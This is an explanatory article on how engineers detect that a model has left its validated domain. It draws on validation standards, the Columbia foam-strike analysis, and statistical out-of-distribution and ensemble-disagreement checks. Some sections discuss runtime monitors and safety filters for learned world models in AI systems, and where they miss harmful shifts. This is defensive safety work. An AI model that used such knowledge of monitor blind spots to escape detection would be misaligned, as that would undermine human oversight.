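# Detecting when the world has left a world model's domain of validity

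## What a domain of validity is and how the world leaves it

A world model predicts what will follow from a given state and action in an environment. Engineers write some world models by hand, such as the equations of flight behind an aircraft's controller. Others are neural networks that learn from recordings, such as the simulators that generate video of what a self-driving car would see if it turned left. A planner can use either kind to test an action before anyone tries it in the world. A proof that a system is safe can also rely on a world model, and the model's limits matter most in that case.

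*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme with three parts: a world model, a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification. The proof applies only to the system inside the model. Suppose that in the model a car always stops within forty metres of braking. A verifier can then prove that a car which brakes fifty metres short of an obstacle never hits it. If the real road freezes and the car needs more than fifty metres to stop, it will hit the obstacle even though the proof is still mathematically correct.

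Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much model error weakens a guarantee. Suppose the specification covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that provably meets the specification in the model then meets it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 90% if ε is one in ten thousand, and about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. But ε is estimated under particular conditions. If those conditions stop holding, ε may no longer bound the model's error, even though the proof is unchanged. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want the relevant parts of a world model to be open to monitoring while the system runs.

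Learned models bring a further difficulty because safety checks often run on the model's own output. *When World Models Lie* (2026) deals with safety filters, which step in when a score of the predicted state falls too low. An error in the prediction carries over into the score, so the filter may step in needlessly or, worse, treat an unsafe state as safe.

### What anyone knows about the domain

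A model's domain of validity is the set of conditions under which its predictions are accurate enough for their purpose. An example in the National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) shows why the definition includes purpose. Experimenters time a total of twelve drops of a bowling ball, a baseball and a basketball from heights of up to 60 metres, and use the results to estimate two uncertain constants in a model of gravity and air resistance. They then want to know how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres. If they need the answer only to within two seconds, the model might be adequate even with rough guesses for the constants, but a more precise answer would require more care.

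A cautious definition of this model's domain includes only the three tested balls, between 10 and 60 metres. A more liberal one includes any ball whose radius and density fall between those of the three, such as the softball. But the softball also differs from the others in the smoothness of its surface, which affects drag and is not in the model. The National Research Council reported in 2012 that most practitioners accept that a model has a domain of applicability, but that defining it with mathematical rigour was still an unsolved problem. Part of the difficulty is one of principle, because finding the edge of the domain requires observing the world beyond it.

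People work with the validation domain, the conditions in which someone has compared the model with observations. In *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), an interview published by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, the engineer William Oberkampf stresses that validation, as he uses the word, means only that somebody has measured the model's accuracy at certain points. The accuracy may be good or bad, and it varies from point to point because any model's simplifications hold better in some places than in others. People have to infer the accuracy between those points. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) uses a stricter sense, in which the domain of validation includes only those inputs for which the model's responses compare favourably with the reference data.

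Finally, the application domain is the set of conditions in which people use the model. Roy and Oberkampf (2012) observe in *Validation* that it generally differs from the validation domain, because testing the whole space of conditions is too expensive or impossible. Some extrapolation is therefore normal. A monitor has to detect when the application domain has moved somewhere the predictions are no longer good enough, which can happen in three ways.

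### A quantity goes outside its tested range

The softball dropped from 100 metres is an example of this, since no one had tested a fall of more than 60. Roy and Oberkampf give a numerical example using invented test data on the thrust of a nozzle. At five pressures between 1 and 3 megapascals, the disagreement between model and experiment ranges from 23.0 to 28.8 newtons. They fit a straight line through the five values, extend it to 6 megapascals, and add an allowance for the scatter, which gives a margin of 45.3 newtons on the prediction there. This is much better than ignoring the problem, but the straight line is a guess about pressures where there is no data, and the margin means little if some new physical effect sets in at 4 megapascals.

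A program can check from its inputs that 100 is more than 60 before it makes any prediction, so it can give a warning before the error occurs. NASA (2026), in a draft handbook that accompanies its standard, recommends this kind of defensive check, for instance on whether an input is past the end of a lookup table. The check should use the boundary of the validated conditions. NASA's standard also defines a model's limits, the broadest bounds within which the model produces results, but these usually lie well outside the validated conditions, so a check placed there gives no warning while the model extrapolates between the two.

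### The relation between quantities changes

A phone shows 50% battery, and its owner knows from experience that 50% means about six hours. Two years later the battery has aged and 50% means three hours. A check on the inputs finds nothing odd, because the percentage is always between 0 and 100.

Relations can even reverse. In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce* (1999), the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright describes a result from economics called Edgeworth's taxation paradox. A tax on a good normally raises its price. In the economist Harold Hotelling's model of an economy with two goods, the same tax can raise the price, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how supply and demand for the two goods interact. A forecaster who had only seen taxes raise prices could therefore get the direction wrong, even for an ordinary tax on an ordinary good.

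Here the signal appears only in the residuals, the differences between what the model predicted and what people then observed, such as the phone dying at hour three. Monitoring therefore can't detect the problem until the model has made at least one wrong prediction, and usually several, since a single one might be chance. It also requires somebody to record the outcomes.

### A left-out influence begins to matter

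A family leaves a full freezer at home for two weeks. They rely on the rule that food at −18 °C keeps for months, which is true as long as the power stays on, as it always has on their street. While they are away, the power fails for two days and then returns. When they get home, the thermometer reads −18 °C and everything in the freezer is solid, so they may not find out that the rule has failed until somebody falls ill.

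Cartwright gives a general account of why rules of this kind are fragile. In her view, many regularities in science hold only *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal", and what keeps the other things equal is usually a particular set-up, which she calls a nomological machine. This is a stable enough arrangement of parts, in a stable enough environment, whose repeated operation produces the regular behaviour that people write down as a law. For example, a planet traces an ellipse when it and the sun attract each other and no other massive body interferes, a condition she calls shielding. Uranus strayed from its predicted path because of Neptune. The physicist Richard Feynman cited this episode to show how one trustworthy law leads to new discoveries, but Cartwright reads it as a failure to describe the circumstances, since the original machine's shielding condition did not hold. Her larger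 claim, that nature has few regularities outside such machines, is contentious, but a monitor's designer needs only the narrower point that a model that has always worked may have done so because of shielding that nobody wrote down. *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them* (Pemberton and Cartwright, 2014) adds that one can sometimes build a disturbance into an enlarged model, for instance by including the other planets, but that the enlarged model is more complicated and may fit fewer cases.

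An influence that a model leaves out sometimes shows up in the residuals, as it did with Uranus. In other cases, like the freezer, it may not show up until the harm is done. The family's only instrument measures the present temperature, which is fine. People who live with hurricanes detect a past thaw by leaving a coin on top of a frozen cup of water, because the coin sinks if the water melts. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the corresponding point about learned models. A model's internal state can be adequate for predicting reward and still omit something that a safety constraint needs, such as whether two objects are touching or what another person intends. A monitor that reads the same state or the same sensors also lacks that information.

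That sharing makes the model and its monitor more likely to fail together. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail at a rate of one in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of one in a million. If the model and its monitor depend on one camera, their joint failure rate can rise towards one in a thousand. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that if a hazard lies outside everything the model can represent, calibrating its probabilities better cannot make it account for that hazard. They propose making the model's assumptions explicit and monitoring them directly, which for the freezer would mean monitoring the power supply.

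The aged battery also involves a left-out influence, since the percentage doesn't account for the cell's chemistry, and many real cases fit both descriptions. For monitoring, the useful distinction is whether the change disturbs predictions that somebody routinely checks. The phone's owner tests the old rule every day, but the family has no test of theirs until they eat the food.

### False alarms, missed changes and delay

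A monitor is a procedure that watches a running system and raises an alarm when the model seems not to fit. It can raise a false alarm, while the model still holds, or miss a change by not raising an alarm in time to be useful. Detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. If the delay lasts longer than the time available to prevent harm, the monitor has in effect missed the change.

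False alarms trade off against the other two. The National Research Council's chapter reports that in Norman, Oklahoma, 90% of next-day high temperatures fall within 6 °F of the US National Weather Service's forecast. An alarm that sounds whenever the forecast misses by more than 6 °F will therefore sound on one day in ten with nothing wrong, so the false-alarm interval, γ, is ten days. Raising the threshold to 12 °F increases γ to about a thousand days, if the errors follow a bell curve and are independent from day to day. If something then changes so that forecasts run 5 °F too low on average, the 6 °F alarm takes an average of two and a half days to sound, and the 12 °F alarm takes about thirty-six.

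Monitors trade false alarms against detection delay because an unlucky day and a changed world both produce a large residual. Anything that makes a monitor slower to react to luck also makes it slower to react to change. Monitors that add up evidence over many days do far better than a fixed threshold on single days, but they face the same trade-off. More informative or more frequent observations can reduce both false alarms and delay.

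Learned models make the trade-off harder. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tests the model as a hypothesis while observations keep arriving. A model learned from finite data never matches its environment exactly, so an alarm against it is justified almost from the start and carries no information. The monitor therefore tests a robust model, which allows a range of probabilities instead of a single value, and raises an alarm only when the world falls outside the range. By design, it misses harmful changes that stay inside the range. The paper also criticises earlier monitors that estimate, for each state separately, how often each outcome follows. These monitors have to see the same states many times before the estimates are precise enough to count as evidence, which delays detection.

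False alarms can undermine a monitor. If every alarm stops the machine, a monitor that raises too many will keep it stopped most of the time, and the operators will look for a way to turn the monitor off. *Towards Safe World Models* therefore recommends measuring a system's availability as well as the harm its monitor prevents.

### Changes from outside and changes the agent causes

Some changes, such as rain, happen whatever the system does. Others are agent-caused shifts, in which the system's own actions or predictions make the data it encounters in use differ from the validation data. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver ever having to intervene. One may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. But human drivers may get used to such vehicles and begin to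 drive more aggressively around them, and then the conclusion might no longer hold, even if the weather and roads stayed the same.

A world model is meant to predict the effects of an agent's actions, so those effects don't in themselves make the model invalid. Ma and colleagues describe a car waiting to turn left across traffic. Whether it waits, creeps forward or accelerates changes what the other drivers do, what the car can see and how much room it has to recover. A model that predicts those responses correctly stays valid while the agent acts. Problems arise when the model doesn't capture the responses, or when they drift as people gain experience of the agent. Testing before release can show little of this, because people have not yet reacted to the release. Dalrymple and colleagues go further and say that, with powerful AI, designers should assume that distribution shift will occur,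 because using such systems is likely to create unprecedented situations.

Each of the three ways of leaving the domain can result from outside changes or from the agent's own actions. A car can meet a steeper hill than anyone tested because a road crew built one or because its own planner chose a new route. Unlike rain, which does not depend on the planner's choices, a shift the agent causes can grow as the agent keeps acting.

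Detecting and responding to a departure from the domain follows a fairly fixed order. Someone first has to write down the conditions under which the model has proved reliable. A program can then check each new situation against those conditions, and compare predictions with outcomes to catch failures that the first check misses. A rule is needed for when the evidence justifies an alarm. After the alarm, a person or program has to find the cause and hand control to a safer fallback while there is still time. Agent-caused change complicates every step, and the hardest question is whether these steps can keep up with a capable agent.

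## Stating the conditions a model was validated under

Simulation engineers have a settled routine for recording these conditions, because they often have to defend a computed number to people who cannot test the real thing. They first name the output they need to answer their question, called the quantity of interest, and the error they can tolerate in it. For a simulator of a car's braking, the quantity of interest might be the stopping distance from 100 km/h. If the planner always keeps five metres in reserve, an error of three metres does no harm. A large error in the temperature of the brake discs may not matter either, because that temperature is not the quantity of interest. NASA requires a record of the model's intended use, which covers the conditions in which the engineers mean to validate the model and the decisions that its results will inform.

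The engineers then list the inputs. In the interview NAFEMS published, Oberkampf sorts them into the physical characteristics of the system, such as the car's mass and tyres, and the conditions acting on it, such as the slope and friction of the road. Each input is an axis of a space, and each experiment is a point in it. Testing every combination of three values for each of 30 inputs would take about 200 trillion experiments, so the tested points are sparse.

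Assumptions need a separate list because they can't be stated as a range of values for a variable. For instance, the simulator may treat the four tyres as identical. NASA's standard requires a record of each assumption, the reason for it and its consequences for the intended use, so the entry for the tyres should explain how one worn tyre affects the stopping distance.

Roy and Oberkampf want modellers and experimenters to design validation experiments together and to measure every input the simulation needs. They also want blind comparisons, in which the experimenters share the inputs but withhold the results until the modellers have made their prediction. Modellers who see the results first may be tempted to adjust the simulator until it agrees. This adjustment, called calibration, is often useful, but it produces a new model whose accuracy nobody has yet measured. If engineers tune the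 simulator's friction coefficient on last year's braking tests, those tests can't also count as evidence that it predicts well. Likewise, a learned world model's training recordings can't count as evidence of its accuracy.

### Measuring the disagreement

Ten stops from the same speed give ten slightly different distances, and a simulator run with uncertain inputs also gives a spread of distances instead of one. A validation metric is a measure of how far apart the two spreads are. Roy and Oberkampf concentrate on one, the area validation metric. For each distance x, let F(x) be the fraction of simulated stops that are no longer than x, and S(x) the same fraction for the measured stops. The metric is the area between the two curves:

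d = ∫ |F(x) − S(x)| dx

Suppose the simulator predicts stops of 35 and 45 metres with equal probability, and two test stops measure 39 and 41 metres. Both pairs average 40 metres, so comparing averages shows no error. But the area between the cumulative distribution curves is 4 metres, because each predicted value is 4 metres from the corresponding measurement.

The metric d is in metres, the unit of the quantity of interest, so engineers can compare it directly with their tolerance. Oberkampf (2007), in *Predictive Capability in Computational Science and Engineering*, argued for physical units over scores scaled by a statistical measure. Dividing the mismatch by the scatter of the measurements would make the model look better when the experiment was sloppier. He also pointed out that a single measurement can never match a predicted distribution, so d stays above zero however good the model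 is. If the simulator predicts anything from 38 to 42 metres with equal probability, and the only test stop measures exactly 40 metres, d is 1 metre.

A mismatch between model and experiment can also come from an error in the experiment. Oberkampf's interviewer, the engineer Gregory Westwater, recalled sets of tests in which the model agreed to within 5% in eight conditions and missed by 15% in a ninth, and two repeats of the ninth test resolved the discrepancy. A validity boundary based on the original nine tests would have wrongly excluded the ninth condition.

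### Predicting where nobody has tested

Roy and Oberkampf list four choices for a condition without data: ignore the model's inaccuracy, recalibrate the model on the data that exist, extrapolate the validation metric, or run more experiments. In their nozzle example, they add 36.8 newtons for numerical error to the extrapolated margin of 45.3 newtons at 6 megapascals. They apply the total as an interval on both sides of the prediction, because they regard the error as a gap in knowledge and have no grounds for calling one value in the interval more likely than another. The probability that the thrust will fall short of 2,600 newtons is then somewhere between 0 and 0.22. A customer who can accept a one-in-ten chance of failure can't tell from this whether to go ahead, and would need a test closer to 6 megapascals.

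The 45.3 newtons represent model-form uncertainty, which arises because the model's equations simplify the world. Engineers can feed uncertain inputs through the model at any pressure, and they can reduce numerical error with a finer calculation. But they learn about errors in the equations mainly by comparing predictions with experiments, and there are none outside the tested region. NAFEMS's *Predictions Outside the Validation Domain* therefore describes model-form uncertainty as the unknown that quickly dominates as inputs move outside that region. The nozzle example, with its invented data, shows that it need not be much larger than the other uncertainties.

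Sometimes the validation domain and the application domain don't overlap. *Uncertainties in Predictions of Material Performance Using Experimental Data* (King, Arsenlis and colleagues, 2012) discusses how materials age in nuclear reactors, which the industry would like to run for up to 80 years. A neutron experiment can take up to seven years, so researchers also bombard samples with ions, which cause damage 100 to 1,000 times faster. But neutrons also turn some atoms into other elements, which changes the material's chemistry as the damage builds up. A model therefore has to extrapolate from ions to neutrons, and then from the doses neutron experiments can reach to the much higher doses of interest, where there is little or no data to check it against.

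King and colleagues describe a common shortcut, which is to calibrate the model's parameters on the available data, assume the equations are right, and compute the answer for the new conditions. They illustrate it with a model of falling objects whose predicted times are consistently too short. Tuning a parameter can hide this error at the tested heights, but the error may grow again at greater ones. Oberkampf had made the same objection to Bayesian calibration, which updates probability distributions over the parameters but still assumes the equations are correct. He proposed carrying the observed mismatch forward into the extrapolated prediction, and claimed that this is more reliable far from the tests. The prediction then at least includes a record of the model's error under the tested conditions.

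When engineers cannot test a whole system, they test its parts and work upwards. King and colleagues give the example of a hypersonic cruise missile. The lowest level of its validation hierarchy consists of unit problems with one physical effect each, such as heat conduction through a material that conducts better in one direction than another. The next level combines effects, such as fast airflow over a heat shield that is burning away. Above that are subsystems, such as the thermal protection, and then whole systems, such as the airframe. Experiments on a unit problem may be run under different conditions from those one level up, and King and colleagues warn that with large extrapolations, new physics or an unexpected coupling between effects may appear only at the higher levels. For example, a driving simulator could have well-tested tyre and pedestrian models and still miss the fact that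 pedestrians jump back when tyres screech.

### What the standards ask

None of this forbids extrapolation. NASA's standard, whose current edition dates from March 2024 and contains 43 requirements, allows engineers to use a model outside its validation domain as long as they stay within the model's limits. It controls extrapolation mainly through records. Developers record the model's assumptions, limits and validation domain, and use them to derive a list of permissible uses. Before anyone uses the model for a new purpose, a use assessment compares the proposed use with that list. The Technical Authority, an independent line of engineering oversight, is responsible for ensuring that the assessment reaches a proper result. A project that doesn't meet a requirement has to explain why.

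The 2024 edition also made guidance for users compulsory rather than recommended. The guidance must include obsolescence criteria, which are the changes to the real system that would invalidate the model. For the braking simulator, these might include a new make of tyre or a software update to the brakes. Such criteria are very close to what the designer of a monitor needs, and the model's developers are best placed to write them.

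The other main family of standards comes from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Its *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019, reaffirmed in 2025) provides a common language and general guidance for structural models. NAFEMS reports that ASME-style frameworks recommend using the validation hierarchy to support predictions when full-scale tests at extreme conditions are impossible. ASME's *Guide to a Model Life Cycle Approach* (2026) covers a model's life from initial requirements through deployment and maintenance to retirement. In describing the guide, ASME notes that its core standards address a model's quantitative accuracy but not the requirements of the end application. Complying with them therefore doesn't establish that a model is good enough for a particular use. ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility*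 (2026) applies a risk-based framework to a knee implant, using a simulation to identify the worst-case size of the part for physical fatigue testing.

None of these documents gives a threshold for how far from its validated conditions a model can be trusted. NAFEMS states that no single metric yet provides one, and that engineering programmes increasingly rely on structured expert judgement instead. For example, the Predictive Capability Maturity Model from Sandia National Laboratories records how far a prediction is from the validation data, how the analysts treated each source of uncertainty, and what risk remains for the managers. This works for a design review that takes weeks, but a monitor on a moving car has to decide in milliseconds, so it needs a rule that a program can apply.

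### Deciding whether a situation is inside

The simplest rule sets a lower and an upper limit for each input and accepts any situation in which every input is within its limits. It takes little computation and is easy to explain, but it ignores combinations of inputs. Suppose engineers tested braking at 130 km/h on dry road and at 50 km/h on ice. Both speeds and both surfaces are within the limits, so the rule also accepts 130 km/h on ice, which nobody tested.

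Checking each input against its own limits also raises too many alarms when there are many inputs. Suppose each input's limits enclose the middle 95% of its normal values. With 30 independent inputs, a normal situation falls within all the limits with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the other 79% of normal situations would set off the alarm. Correlation between the inputs raises the pass rate, which would be 95% if all 30 moved in step. For independent inputs, reaching 95% means widening each range until it covers 99.83% of normal values. Engineers would then need many hundreds of observations of every input to locate the limits, and the wider ranges would let more abnormal values through.

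A convex hull handles combinations better. It is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the tested points, like an elastic band around pins on a board, or the triangle that the National Research Council draws between its three tested balls. If the engineers add a test at 50 km/h on dry road, the hull of the three tests is a triangle that leaves out 130 km/h on ice. With many inputs, however, the hull can become so small that it leaves out ordinary situations. Suppose engineers test 30 inputs by moving one at a time to its lowest and highest value while they keep the other 29 in the middle, which makes 60 tests. If each input's distance from its middle is measured as a fraction of the way to its extreme, the hull contains only points where the 30 fractions add up to at most one. A situation in which every input is just 4% of the way to its extreme is outside the hull,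 because the fractions add up to 1.2. The model may also be inaccurate inside the hull, because all the tests may be on its edge, with none near the middle, where the model could be at its worst.

Another rule measures the distance to the nearest validation point and raises an alarm when it is too large. This detects gaps inside the hull, but someone has to decide how many kilometres per hour are equivalent to one degree of slope, usually by dividing each input by its standard deviation. Asked how to judge whether a situation is close enough to the validation domain, Oberkampf replied that one first has to ask what "close" means in a space with many dimensions. With 30 independent, normally distributed inputs, two ordinary situations are typically 7.7 standard deviations apart, give or take about one. If one input in one of them moves three standard deviations from its average, a glaring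 anomaly on its own, the typical distance rises only to about 8.2, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation of the other 29 inputs.

The obvious remedy is to use fewer inputs. The National Research Council recommends a sensitivity analysis, which finds the inputs that noticeably affect the output. If only four of the 30 affect the stopping distance, about 81% of normal situations fall within 95% limits on those four, and a few dozen tests can cover the input space reasonably well. But a sensitivity analysis usually runs on the model itself, and an input that hardly affects the model's output may strongly affect the real car in conditions the model gets wrong. All three rules also check one situation at a time, whereas statistical tests on a stream of inputs can detect a drift that no single reading shows.

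### The foam strike on Columbia

People can disregard the boundary even when it is clear. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how, while the shuttle was in orbit, engineers used a model called Crater to estimate the damage to its heat-resistant tiles.

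Crater is a single formula. It grew out of a 1966 equation for the impact of tiny meteoroids on Apollo spacecraft, which engineers adapted to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985:

p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_P^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole, L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the projectile, V is the projectile's speed perpendicular to the tile, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the strength and density of the tile. Engineers had checked the formula against ice in 1978 and against foam in 1979 and 1999, always with small projectiles and single tiles. In those tests it predicted deeper holes than the projectiles made, so the engineers regarded it as conservative. According to the Board, its precision outside those conditions is unknown.

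| Quantity | Validated range | Foam strike, as analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second |

The foam's volume was 400 times that of the largest test projectile, and the engineers at the time believed it was 640 times. The table also shows that the size of the gap depends on what one measures. Of the formula's own inputs, three were well within the tested range and the diameter was too large by a factor of three. The figure of 400 appears only when one multiplies the dimensions together. Even so, a simple limit on each input was enough to detect that the foam was outside the tested range, without the complications that come with 30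 inputs.

Nobody had tested larger pieces because, according to the Board, people did not believe such debris could ever hit the shuttle. Flight experience had contradicted this belief for twenty years. A piece measuring 19 by 12 inches came off the same part of the tank in 1983, and another in October 2002 had a volume of 240 cubic inches, 80 times the test limit. Nobody revised the validation record, which still relied on the assumption that large debris would not hit the shuttle.

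Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium beneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction because Crater had overestimated the damage in the calibration tests, and because the formula ignored the dense lower layer of the tile, which is much stronger than the outer part. But the tests covered only small projectiles, so they didn't establish that Crater would also overestimate the damage from a block with 400 times the volume. The formula did omit the dense layer, but nobody had measured how well that layer withstood a block of this size.

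Analysts also discounted a prediction of damage to the wing's leading edge, which is made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels, not tiles. They used a similar formula, calibrated on ice in 1984, that predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. The one scenario that reached the panels had an angle of 21 degrees, but they judged that the panels would hold because foam is less dense than ice. The leading edge was the part that failed, and the Board's later impact tests showed that foam could knock a 16-by-17-inch hole in such panels, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*. Taking Crater's tile prediction more seriously would not have located the fatal damage, though it might have strengthened the case for looking at the wing.

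Engineers had asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, and managers had turned them down. The engineers understood that they would get pictures only if they could show a "mandatory need", but their analysis was too uncertain to show one, which was why they wanted the pictures. On 24 January, the ninth day of the flight, they presented their results at 7 a.m. and stressed the uncertainties, including the size of the foam compared with Crater's data. They still concluded that the analysis showed no threat to the flight. An hour later a manager summarised the briefing for the mission's management team. He mentioned uncertainty about the foam's size, the place it had hit and the angle, but he described Crater as the "official evaluation tool" and did not mention that it was being used far outside its test data. Nobody asked a technical question. Some options had already gone by then. The Board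 judged that a second shuttle, Atlantis, might have reached the crew if managers had established the damage before the seventh day.

So the engineers knew they were outside the model's domain before anyone relied on the result. The Board adds that they did not fully comprehend how much this compromised their prediction. They had no rule for what to do in that case, such as treating the damage as unknown until someone had inspected it. Instead, in practice, they had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. NASA's standard for models grew partly out of the Board's findings, which helps to explain its emphasis on records and on reporting uncertainty to decision-makers.

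NASA also had an informal boundary. Staff called a problem "in-family" if they had met, analysed and understood it before, and "out-of-family" otherwise. The contractor first classed the strike as out-of-family, but managers then began comparing it with earlier strikes that shuttles had survived. The rules let a programme approve even out-of-limits performance as in-family if it had happened before. A boundary that widens each time it is crossed without disaster is a poor guide to where the model is accurate.

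### Influences nobody listed

A boundary covers only the quantities that someone thought to include. Crater's tests used single tiles, whereas the shuttle carries its tiles in groups. The Board mentions this difference in its text, but its two tables of limits have no row for it, and Crater's formula has no term for it. If the foam had been small enough to satisfy every row, the strike would have passed a range check, a hull rule, and a distance rule, because all three use the same columns of numbers.

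Engineers can leave out fewer conditions by recording what stayed constant during the validation tests as well as what they varied, because a condition that never changed has no measured effect and is easy to forget. If every braking test took place on a track with no other traffic, "no other traffic" belongs in the record. Engineers can turn such entries into checks that run alongside the model, and in some systems they can prove that the checks are sufficient, provided that the proof's assumptions are complete. But the list of constants is endless, since the tests also took place under one country's traffic law and on one manufacturer's tarmac, so somebody has to judge which constants to record.

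## Checking whether the current situation resembles the validated ones

Range limits and hulls work on inputs somebody can name and measure, such as speed and slope. They are little use for a camera image, whose million or so pixel values nearly always stay within their normal ranges, even in a scene unlike any in the training data. For such inputs, engineers use statistical checks. Some compare new inputs with the validated ones, and others measure how uncertain the model is about its prediction. These checks all work before anyone knows the outcome, so they can prevent an action as well as explain an accident. But because they measure how unfamiliar a situation is, they can miss errors in familiar situations and raise false alarms in unfamiliar ones.

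### Comparing two batches

Suppose the engineers who built the braking simulator kept the road friction readings from their validation tests, and cars in use now send back new ones. A two-sample test estimates whether two such batches could plausibly come from the same distribution. A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(x) be the fraction of the old readings that are no larger than x, and G(x) the same fraction of the new readings. The area validation metric measures the whole area between two curves of this kind, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only the widest gap:

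D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

D is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if the two batches don't overlap at all. Chance alone makes D larger than 0, so the test needs a threshold. If the batches contain n and m independent readings and nothing has changed, D exceeds

1.36 · √((n + m) / (n · m))

about 5% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Now suppose the roads become slightly more slippery, so that the average friction drops from 0.70 to 0.68, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, while the standard deviation stays at 0.10. If the readings follow a bell curve, about 46% of the old readings and 54% of the new ones fall below 0.69, where the gap is widest, so the true distance is about 0.08. Whether the test detects this shift depends on the size of the batches.

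| Readings in each batch | Threshold for D | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.192 | about 1 in 6 |
| 500 | 0.086 | about 7 in 10 |
| 2,000 | 0.043 | almost certain |

With 500 readings, the true distance is slightly below the threshold, but the test still usually detects the shift because D is the widest gap between the two curves, and random variation tends to make that gap wider than the true distance.

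These figures assume independent readings, but a car that logs friction ten times a second mostly repeats measurements of the same stretch of road. If each batch of 500 consists of 50 distinct readings, each logged ten times, D exceeds 0.086 more than 90% of the time even when the distribution of friction hasn't changed.

As with range limits, checking many inputs weakens the test. If engineers keep the overall rate of false alarms near 5% across 30 inputs, the threshold for batches of 500 rises to about 0.12, and the chance of detecting the change in friction falls to roughly one in four. Testing a million pixels separately would be hopeless. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways around this by applying artificial shifts of different sizes to several datasets. The best method used a classifier already trained on another task to reduce each input to a few numbers,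 then ran two-sample tests on those numbers. The paper also tested classifiers trained to tell old inputs from new ones. These tended to help identify what had changed and whether the change was harmful.

Batch tests are particularly weak at detecting changes in rare events. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) notes that tropical cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If every cyclone changed and the rest of the weather stayed the same, D for any one variable could grow by at most 0.005. The threshold falls that low only when each batch has about 150,000 independent points.

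Collecting a batch also takes time. A car that gets one independent friction reading a minute needs more than eight hours to collect 500. A batch test can therefore show that a fleet is now driving in winter conditions, but it can't warn a single car about a patch of ice ahead.

### Scoring a single situation

An out-of-distribution score is a number that should be high when an input is unlike the training or validation data. A monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. One simple score is the distance from the input to the nearest validation point. For images, engineers often train a network to compress a picture into a few numbers and then rebuild it. If the training pictures all show dry roads, the network will usually rebuild a dry road well and a flooded one badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as the score.

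Engineers can also train a generative model to estimate how probable each input is, and raise an alarm for improbable ones. However, a generative model can assign a higher probability to foreign data than to its own training data. Consider 30 independent inputs that each follow a bell curve. The most probable combination has all 30 at exactly their average values. Its probability density is about three million times that of an ordinary situation, in which the inputs are scattered around their averages, yet it practically never occurs. If the sensors break and all show their average values, the density is at its maximum and the alarm doesn't go off. An alarm for unusually high densities as well as low ones would catch the broken sensors, but it would miss a situation with 29 inputs at their averages and the other 5.5 standard deviations away, because its density is about the same as that of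 an ordinary situation.

Better networks can't remove the problem entirely, because a useful detector has to accept most validated situations. Suppose a fifth of the validation tests took place on ice, and the engineers tolerate false alarms in 5% of validated situations. The detector can flag at most a quarter of icy situations, even if all of its false alarms occur on ice. If every road freezes, it raises no alarm at least three times out of four, although the model may be at its worst on ice. A batch test would detect the change in the proportion of icy roads.

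The same argument shows that any detector that scores one input at a time will miss some shifts. If the world changes so that only a few of the situations the detector accepts still occur, it differs greatly from the validated world, but the detector never raises an alarm. So no method can learn to detect every shift, and any claim that a detector works depends on an assumption about which shifts will occur. Also, if the same input can occur in both the old world and the new one, no rule that uses only that input can always tell which world it came from.

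### Disagreement between models

Another approach trains several copies of the model on the same data, each starting from different random settings. Their predictions tend to be similar where the data are plentiful and to differ where there are no data, because nothing in the training pulls them together there. The size of the difference can serve as a score for how unfamiliar the current situation is.

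The score should distinguish between two reasons for uncertainty. Nobody can predict a coin toss, but five good models of the coin will all give heads a probability of one half. Uncertainty due to noise of this kind is called aleatoric, and more data will not reduce it. Uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge is called epistemic, and it is what a monitor needs to measure. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use a measure that separates the two in their system UNISafe, which protects robots that plan with a learned world model. Each of K networks predicts a whole distribution for the next state, and the score u is

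u = H(average of the K distributions) − average of the K values of H

Here H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. UNISafe uses the version H(p) = −log ∫ p(x)² dx, because u can then be computed exactly for bell curves, without slow sampling. If all the networks predict the same distribution, u is zero, however wide that distribution is.

If two networks predict a car's stopping distance with a mean of 40 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres, u is 0. If their means are instead 38 and 42 metres, u is 0.38. With those same means but standard deviations of 4 metres, u falls to 0.12, because the 4-metre gap is smaller relative to the noise. For two networks, u cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69.

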